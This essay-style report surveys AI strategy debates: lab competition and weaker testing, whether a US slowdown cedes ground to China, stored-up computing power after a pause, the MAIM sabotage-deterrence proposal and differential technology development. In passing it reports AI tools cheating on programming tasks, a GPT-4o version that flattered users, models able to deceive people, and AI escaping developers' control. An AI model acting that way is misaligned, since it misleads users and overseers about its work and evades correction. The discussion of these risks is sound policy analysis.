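Brundage mainly argues that competition makes developers careless. In 2025, he read the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as all allowing a company to relax its safeguards if others did so first. He also gives two examples of developers already being careless.

The first is testing time. In about 2023, companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months. By 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of this, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies should have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and Anthropic's Claude Code and similar tools sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive,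 because far more people were using these products by 2025 and would have found more faults even if testing had not become worse.

His second example, security, is stronger. RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers, while the companies expected to build extremely powerful systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 prosecutors accused a Google employee of stealing AI secrets. Poor security weakens the case for racing, because a country's rivals can steal what it builds.

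Brundage's forecasts for 2025 seem to have been right about the direction but too early by several months or more. He expected AI to be superhuman in almost all of coding and mathematics by the end of that year, and to have transformed cybersecurity. But according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, came only in 2026. Amodei dates the sharp acceleration in AI research to the summer of 2026. Brundage also expected AI to make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of 2025. This forecast is harder to check, because test answers reveal little about whether someone could carry out an attack.

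His forecast that AI will do nearly all computer work by the end of 2027 still has a year left. Amodei's remark in November 2026 that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain" is consistent with it but is a much weaker claim. If this forecast also turns out to be a year or so too early, governments will have more time to agree on standards, but the incentive to cut corners will remain.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

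The most common objection to a one-sided slowdown is that China would not join it. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former chief adviser on AI, as saying the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

The arithmetic supports Amodei if China keeps up its present pace. If American developers worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' progress while Chinese developers made twelve, and a lead of six or seven months would almost vanish. The extra year or two that he wants would use up more than the entire lead. He accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead, so he also wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against the theft and copying of American models.

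But if American companies slowed down, China might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American work. Besides copying models, Chinese companies adopt methods that American companies have already proved. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time, and the gap might stay the same or even grow. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate research would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk thinks they probably would not eliminate it.

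Delaying public release does not slow what companies build internally, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, so it offers little protection against AI that escapes control before release. Limits on development would help more with that danger, but they use up more of the lead.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which amounts to a lead of one or two years. It argues that ordinary safety rules would reduce that lead too little to decide the race. This answers people who cite China as a reason to oppose testing requirements, but it does not answer the same objection to a slowdown or a pause, either of which would reduce the lead far more.

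A larger lead may not make the United States willing to slow down either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. If policymakers decide this way, a promise to slow down once the lead is safe will never take effect.

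If only the United States slowed down, it could also become the declining state in Fearon's sense and be tempted to cut off more of China's chip supply or threaten Chinese data centres. A slowdown by both countries would avoid this.

### Stored-up computing power

Factories can keep making chips during a pause on AI training. If companies keep buying them, they will have far more computing power when the pause ends, and could make several years' progress in one jump. This could be more dangerous than steady development, because safety researchers and rival governments would have no time to adapt.

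If the computing power available for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, it would only double during a six-month pause but would grow sixteenfold during a two-year pause. Astral Codex Ten counts a tenfold increase in computing power as one or two years of progress, so a sixteenfold increase would be worth about 1.2 to 2.4 years. Developers could therefore recover most or all of the lost time soon after a two-year pause ended.

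Several things would make the jump smaller. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if the law barred them from training bigger models, although they would still want chips to run existing ones. Governments could also end the pause gradually by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. MIRI's draft would at least let governments see the build-up, because they would already be tracking the chips. Amodei's plan largely avoids the problem because companies would go on training.

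Better algorithms also accumulate during a pause, and they are harder to track than chips. Researchers can develop them on small computers, so MIRI wants to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Even then, a gradual restart works only if every major power keeps to it. A government that suspected a rival of planning to speed ahead would have a strong reason to do so first.

The objection is therefore strongest against a long pause that covers only training and ends all at once. Even such a pause could be worthwhile if researchers used the time to learn how to control more capable systems. Amodei thinks this would have been a poor bet in 2023, when models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour researchers needed to study. He thinks it is a much better bet now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks.

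### The cost of delay

Slowing down also delays any good AI would do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. *ModelTalk*, a podcast by Schneider, Lambert and Sun, discusses the cancer cures that an eighteen-month pause might delay, among other drawbacks.

The deaths caused by delaying advanced AI have to be weighed against the risk the delay removes. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one in five of those deaths. An eighteen-month delay would then lead to 18 million more deaths, or about 0.2% of the world's population. On those figures, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points would save more lives on average than it lost, even counting only people alive today.

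That is a low bar, so people who think the danger is at all serious tend to find this objection weak. But a pause would not necessarily meet it. Researchers might learn little in the extra time, or a less careful developer might ignore the pause and build more advanced systems first. The delay would then lead to deaths without making the world safer. A pause would also do less harm if existing systems stayed in use, as they would under MIRI's draft, because doctors and scientists could keep finding new uses for them.

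### The reception in 2026

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These endorsements commit the companies to very little until someone defines the pace. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ModelTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause.

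President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and repeated that whoever wins AI wins. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Zuckerberg also rejects a general slowdown, and in August he called for measures to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. In these statements, none of the three answered the argument about losing control.

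Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Critics of the companies share the suspicion but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed limits. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he does not want AI companies to police themselves. A law that the companies did not write would meet this objection better than an agreement between them. By November, Amodei was asking for a law.

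Public opinion had also shifted. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ModelTalk that anger about data centres had merged with fear of uncontrolled AI, bringing together people who had long distrusted each other. This gave politicians a reason to act that they had lacked when the debate was mainly about human extinction.

The Chinese response was hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep China short of chips while the United States slows down. Keeping the American lead may make a slowdown acceptable in Washington, but it gives Beijing little reason to join one.

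## The case for deterring a bid for dominance with the threat of sabotage

Rivals who do not trust each other enough to agree on a slowdown might still deter each other from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the United States and China are already close to this position, because each can threaten to sabotage any AI project that would let the other dominate. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

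### How the threat would work

Suppose the United States starts a crash programme to build superintelligence. If it succeeds and keeps control of the system, it can dominate China. If it loses control, the system endangers China as much as anyone else. China therefore has a reason to stop the programme either way, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it has the means, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage. American leaders can work this out too, so they should see little point in starting. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese programme. Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, as long as both governments understand their situation.

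Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter recursive self-improvement without human researchers, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think the developer would probably lose control, because present safeguards are unreliable.

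The largest training runs depend on power and cooling that a rival could disrupt. Their results are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, which makes sabotage harder to detect. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the site during construction.

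A threatened state could escalate in steps, first spying on its rival, then secretly degrading the rival's training runs, and then attacking openly with cyberweapons. Beyond that, it could physically attack data centres or power plants, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Much of their proposal is meant to keep such a conflict small. Governments would tell each other in advance how they would respond to different kinds of AI development, so that none of them mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies would build large data centres far from cities. Inspections would separate dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, and AI inspectors might one day examine a project's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. Both sides would also agree not to fortify their data centres,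 just as the superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation.

### How it differs from racing and pausing

A country that races tries to slow its rival while speeding itself up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that under MAIM each side slows the other, so both go more slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the new Manhattan Project that the U.S.-China Commission recommended, because satellites could easily spot it and China would act before it was finished.

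*Superintelligence Strategy* also dismisses a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt, so each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MAIM would leave most AI development alone, and governments would still compete to make chips and to use AI in their economies and armed forces.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that the fear of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the threat could enforce a later agreement to halt dangerous work. Someone who wants a pause could therefore support MAIM as a way to enforce it.

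### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Damage to an AI project, with wider conflict as a last resort |
| When a state must carry it out | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival finishes a dangerous system |
| What the other side can see | Missile launches and much of the arsenal | Data centres and chips, but little of the progress in software |
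| Recovery afterwards | None that would matter to the leaders who started the war | Likely, after a delay that depends on the damage |

The difference in timing matters most, because under MAIM a government cannot wait to see whether an alarm is false. It has to act on a judgement about what its rival is going to do. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM therefore reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, and makes striking first the normal way to keep order.

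Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM depends on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so its case is weak evidence of what would happen if the United States attacked a Chinese AI project.

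*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast in a formal model. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of making the attempt. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize must be worth more than 9,100 when the chance of success is 10%, but only about 122 when it is 90%. A secure second strike therefore makes waiting safe. Waiting is not safe in a race to AGI, because in the model the loser has no way to retaliate against the winner, and shares the disaster if the winner loses control. MAIM would give the trailing state a way to punish the leader, but only until the leader finishes.

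A state that expects to recover from sabotage is harder still to deter. In a March 2025 commentary, the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, and a sabotaged attempt would leave it 10 worse off than not trying. If sabotage works half the time, trying is worth 45 on average. In this example, the threat deters only if sabotage succeeds more than about 91% of the time, or if the saboteur can impose some further penalty. A weaker threat could deter a government that seriously feared losing control of its own system.

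Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals could save their severest threats for the riskiest methods, which would push the state towards safer ones. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, everyone would know what it intended. This is a reasonable case that sabotage can slow a project down, but it doesn't show that MAIM would deter the project. It also leaves open what a government should do once a nuclear-armed rival has ignored its warnings.

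### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that both would often get this wrong. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed far fewer resources than American equivalents. A large purchase of chips may also be innocent. Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling them for a national cloud computing service, which Washington might mistake for a bid for superintelligence.

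Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose a spy agency watches 20 large projects, only one of which is dangerous. If it has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

Closer spying would reduce the errors, but the same spies could steal the technology, so the target has good reason to keep them out. It also has reason to spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

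Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments would misread each other with or without MAIM, and that agreed inspections would at least give them better information. This answer works if governments would attack a threatening project anyway, since it is then better to have clear warnings and limited steps. But if they would usually respond to an alarm by spending more on their own AI, a policy of sabotage could turn a mistake about a rival's progress into an attack.

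There are reasons to doubt that governments would attack by default. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether leaders would have enough foresight to consider an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That shows that governments would have the option, but not that they would use it. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, which might leave only the much more dangerous option of bombing data centres. Chinese leaders may also prefer to let American companies take the lead and then copy them, in which case sabotaging American projects would hurt China too.

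### Red lines and early attacks

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what would trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" is too vague a trigger, and propose the start of an intelligence recursion instead. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would take months to years by most projections, and that states could set an earlier red line if there were enough transparency.

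They also argue that some vagueness is useful. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could draw a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Mueller makes the related point that a precise red line lets an opponent come right up to it safely. But an attack that took down the power grid would be obvious, whereas the share of AI research done by AI systems can rise gradually, so two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a recursion had begun.

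The state being watched may also disagree about which side is the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. A government that sees its AI companies as ordinary businesses is unlikely to accept that an attack on them is self-defence.

The uncertainty gives both sides a reason to attack too early. A state that expects its rival to sabotage its project may sabotage the rival's first. A state that waits may also lose its chance, because a rival that completes superintelligence might be able to block any attack. Rehman and his co-authors warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor information could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such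 as Russia, might choose outright war if it could neither sabotage its rivals nor steal their models. They propose starting with small attacks that show displeasure and leave time to talk.

This remedy works only if small attacks remain possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI makes data centres very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes will be left. An agreement not to fortify data centres would help, but companies also need strong security to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend. Companies' security is currently weak enough that this is mostly a future problem.

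### Hidden and dispersed projects

Sabotage is also harder if there is no single project to attack. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on the most advanced models, some with many sites. Mazarr says neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

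Their response is strongest for a project that needs the largest training runs, and it weakens as better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help when development becomes less centralised, but Arnold points out that these inspectors do not yet exist and might arrive too late.

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so he thinks no single moment would give one side control of the world or justify an attack. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, while the United States keeps up with its rivals, watches them closely and makes its own systems hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and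 Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, partly because it would not disrupt American progress.

Resilience is closer to second-strike capability than MAIM is, because a state that can absorb an attack has less reason to panic. But if power could shift suddenly, resilience would also protect a state's bid for dominance and leave its rival with no limited way to stop it.

### Protect, threaten and reassure

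In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways for a state that fears an attack to prevent one: protect its AI projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that there is no need to attack.

A state can protect its projects by hiding or hardening them, spreading the work across more sites and keeping spare capacity. It pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Some cyberattacks are so cheap that a rival may try them even if they will probably fail. A state could instead destroy its rival's means of attack first, but this could start the war it wants to avoid.

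Threats cost the United States less to prepare because it already maintains a large military. Its nuclear weapons discourage any massive attack but do much less to discourage a small or untraceable one. Threatening to damage the rival's AI in return may not work either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own weaker programme to destroy a stronger one.

Reassurance could include joint research, exchanges of technology or openness about a project's aims. Mueller thinks such offers work best when the benefits last only while the other side behaves well. A state could also deliberately leave its AI open to attack, as MAIM requires. Mueller doubts this would be easy for the United States, whose AI is spread across many private companies with ample spare capacity.

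These approaches partly conflict. Mueller writes, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." Building a data centre far from cities saves lives if somebody attacks it, but it also makes a rival more willing to consider an attack, because the victim is less likely to escalate when no civilians have died. Secrecy is a harder choice, because a hidden project is difficult to sabotage, but a rival that suspects it exists may assume the worst. If the owner opens the project to inspection, the rival can check that it is harmless but may also learn how to copy or attack it.

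Some measures avoid most of this conflict. Spare capacity and better ways to trace cyberattacks protect a state without giving it much new power to harm others. Mueller also recommends talks on shared risks, and advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. The American government has limited influence over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by making the technology sound as powerful as possible.

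## The case for speeding up some technologies and slowing others

Supporters of differential technology development want to speed up technologies that protect people and delay dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. People who want to race or pause, by contrast, mostly argue about the speed of AI as a whole.

### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up some technologies and slowing others in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of any technology with a large market, because there are many independent states and nobody can watch them all. A ban that a few people break is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but it is useless against a machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single release could be fatal.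 Governments can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed this into an approach for governments and research funders, modelled on low-emission energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. The paper recommends advancing three kinds of technology, and its co-author Anders Sandberg gives examples in a chapter of the same name. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm it can do without changing it. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does. Some people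 hope that human enhancement could become a substitute for AI.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political argument to the idea in a 2023 essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his position defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) calls for protective technology that also spreads power instead of concentrating it. When attack is easy, Buterin expects people to end up under the rule of whoever can protect them. He also thinks central authorities can themselves be dangerous, and criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

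Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe even if the wrong side is in charge. He disagrees with Bostrom, who listed surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce. Bostrom also thought that advances that help attack and defence equally were useful if responsible countries made them, because they would increase those countries' lead. That view is close to Aschenbrenner's case for racing.

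### Order and speed

Sandberg states the rule as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Under this rule, the order in which technologies arrive matters, not how fast they all advance.

Suppose a dangerous technology would arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 15. Doubling the speed of all research would bring them forward to 5 and 7.5 years. Halving it would push them back to 20 and 30, and the dangerous technology would still arrive first. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years and bringing the defence forward by two would close the gap.

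Doubling the speed of all research would still cut the time people go without protection from five years to two and a half. Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue for getting superintelligence early. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence could quickly build defences against self-copying machines, while those machines would do little to make superintelligence safe. But a shorter gap also gives governments less time to react. People who accept the rule can still reach opposite conclusions about AI, depending on whether they see it mainly as a danger or as protection against other dangers.

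### If everything gets built eventually

Bostrom also proposed what Sandberg calls the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. If the conjecture is true, no ban can prevent such a capability permanently.

The conjecture is hard to test, because someone may still make an invention that nobody has made yet. It also doesn't predict when an invention will be made. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but most of it went unbuilt until 1991.

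The order in which technologies arrive matters even if the conjecture is true. Sandberg points out that people could have developed vaccines before long sea voyages began. The world would still have ended up with both ships and vaccines, but the Americas would have escaped enormous epidemics. Some disasters would also be too large to recover from, so a world that developed a dangerous technology before the defence against it might never develop the defence. A ban that delayed a weapon by twenty years and then collapsed would be a success if the defence was ready by then. Sandberg finds that bans work best on technologies that need large, visible facilities or that few people want, and that none of the bans he examined was completely effective.

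Some technologies cannot be developed before others. Aircraft could not be built until there were light, powerful engines, and some defences depend on the technology they protect against. Amodei made this point about AI, arguing that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. In such cases, the most anyone can do is shorten the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the defence against it.

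Sandberg has another reason to prefer speeding up defences to banning weapons. A protective technology needs only one funder who sees its value, just as a dangerous one needs only one developer who misjudges it. If 20 funders each independently had a 10% chance of backing a neglected defence, the chance that at least one would do so is about 88%. This helps most with invention, since one funder can pay for a laboratory but can rarely pay to protect a whole country.

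### Telling defence from attack

A useful test for whether to speed up a technology is whether a state would be glad for its rival to have it too. Disease surveillance easily passes this test. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042, after waste water monitoring has already helped stop two others. Within a day or so of scientists sequencing the new virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Filtered air slows its spread, and when testers find the virus, enough people wear masks or stay at home to end the outbreak in two months. None of this weakens another country's forces, and neighbouring countries benefit because fewer infected travellers arrive. It is harder to say how well biological defences would work against a deliberate attack.

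Missile defence undermines strategic stability because it is far more useful to a state that attacks first than to one that waits, as China's position facing the American shield illustrates. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and its rival has a shield that stops 80% of them. If the country fires first, 20 missiles get through, so the shield offers little protection. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90 missiles on the ground, only 10 remain to retaliate, and only two of those get through.

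### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

The same technology can favour attack at one level of investment and defence at another. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a simple model of cyberattacks. An attacker and a defender both search a system for unknown flaws. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it. If the system has N flaws, and A and D are the efforts of the attacker and the defender, measured in the flaws each expects to find, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

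min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The rest is the share that the defender misses. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
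| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders put little effort into searching for flaws in software, they rarely find the same ones, so more searching helps the attacker. Once the defender has found almost all the flaws, more searching helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land warfare, where an attacker can concentrate its forces on any gap in a thinly held border. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through Belgium in 1940. If both sides had been given twice the resources, France might have defended itself better.

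The cyberattack model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. If both sides used similar AI tools and tended to find the same flaws, the defender would do better than the table suggests. But companies constantly write new software, and many users are slow to install fixes, so the period that favours attackers could last a long time. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect of automated searching is ambiguous.

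Giving defenders better tools first could reduce the danger in the middle stage. In the model, if defenders raised their effort to 8 while attackers stayed at 5, the attackers could expect one usable flaw instead of 2.5. A company applies differential development to access when it gives a new AI model to the maintainers of important software before releasing it more widely.

More investment doesn't always end up favouring defence. For missiles fired at a warship, Garfinkel and Dafoe estimate the number of hits as Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A), where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its target, and Q the chance that a missile that gets through hits the ship. If P is 80% and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce two hits, and a hundred against a hundred produce twenty. The defender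 can probably use only so many interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way. A ship is much smaller than a country, but if the same pattern applies to cities, a defence against nuclear missiles could let through too many to protect cities from a full attack and still undermine a rival's ability to retaliate.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* gives a further reason for caution. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily on weapons and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. A partial shift towards defence could therefore leave states worse off. The model seems a poor guide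 to engineered pathogens, which could make even a short war extremely destructive.

### Drexler's proposal

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI could let states build defences on a scale that has never been possible. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he expects AI to make it much faster to design, produce and deploy almost any complex system. He calls this "hypercapability".

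Drexler argues that no government can be sure how fast AI will advance, which weapons its rivals will invent or who would win a war in which both sides used AI. Racing for dominance is therefore a gamble that could end in catastrophe. AI could also make every country much richer, so a secure share of the gains would become more attractive than risking everything to dominate. Drexler thinks rivals might then agree to deploy defences together.

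He rejects the usual search for technologies that naturally favour defence, because it assumes that both sides deploy attacking and defending weapons in similar numbers. The missile formula shows how much the number of weapons could matter. With one interceptor for each of 1,000 missiles, 200 get through, but with four for each, fewer than two do, still assuming that the interceptors do not interfere with each other.

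States would also need to know that their rivals were building defences and not secretly preparing to attack. Drexler hopes AI could help develop inspection systems that show whether a state is keeping its promises without exposing sensitive information. AI could also help produce software and supply chains that both sides can check.

The transition is the hardest part. The factories that produce millions of defensive drones could presumably produce offensive ones, so the plan depends on verification from the start. A country that finished its defences first could also neutralise its rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival, like Fearon's declining state, would have a reason to attack before the work was complete. Drexler wants coordinated deployment for this kind of reason, but coordination would be difficult if the whole transformation took only months, as he thinks possible.

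Drexler also assumes that people can steer the AI, which supporters of a pause doubt. If they are right, the most urgent protective technology is a reliable way to control AI, and it has to come before the systems he wants to use. For now, though, he asks only that governments prepare plans for a change of course later, when the danger becomes harder to ignore. Governments would lose little by preparing, even if the change never came.

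### Dual use, foresight and commercial incentives

Many technologies help both attack and defence. Sandberg thinks the approach works best for simple technologies that act directly on a problem, and worst for general-purpose ones, whose effects are too mixed to predict. AI is extremely general, so the approach is poorly suited to deciding whether to speed up or slow down AI as a whole. It is more useful to ask which kinds of AI research should come first. Even then, helpful and dangerous research can be hard to separate, because methods for making a system follow instructions also make it more useful to an army.

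Experts can also be badly wrong about what a technology will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, predicted that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Sandberg, who tells both stories, still thinks foresight is sometimes good enough. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Quantum computers could one day break nearly all current encryption, so Google and the US National Security Agency, among others, are already working on encryption that would resist them. In both cases the danger follows from the basic nature of the technology.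 The effects of a new AI method on the balance of power are usually much harder to predict.

Companies also have little reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive. Public support can change this, as it did for solar power. The price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%, and eventually the panels sell without support. The market for protective technologies is weaker, because people buy electricity every day but few will pay for protection against an attack that has never happened. There is some commercial interest, however. 80,000 Hours reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay.

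Buterin suggests using liability law to create demand for better security. If an AI caused a catastrophe by taking over someone's computers or laboratory equipment, the owner would be partly liable. He admits this would not restrain militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. Governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. This is a serious gap for strategic stability because rival states fund much of the most dangerous research themselves.

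### When there is too little time

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that defences take too long. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody will have rebuilt the world's software, ventilation and vaccine production by then. Speeding up good technologies would not be enough, so governments would also have to slow dangerous ones.

Buterin prefers to start with liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One way to do this would be to put a security chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in ordinary laptops. The hardware would keep running only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed an approval each week. The same approval would cover every machine, so nobody could switch off one country's data centres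 and leave another's running.

This is in effect a pause held in reserve, and it would help most if researchers used the time to finish the defences. It avoids the unfairness of a one-sided slowdown, but any of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The United States and China would both have to accept that risk before knowing whether they would ever need the pause.

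## Whether a lead in AI could become decisive, or power will shift slowly

How much a country has to fear from falling behind in AI depends on what its rival could do with a lead. Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough to make complete world domination possible. A smaller advantage could still win a war or make a country much richer, but other states could resist together and might eventually catch up. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing a race would be much less frightening if the winner gained only this smaller advantage.

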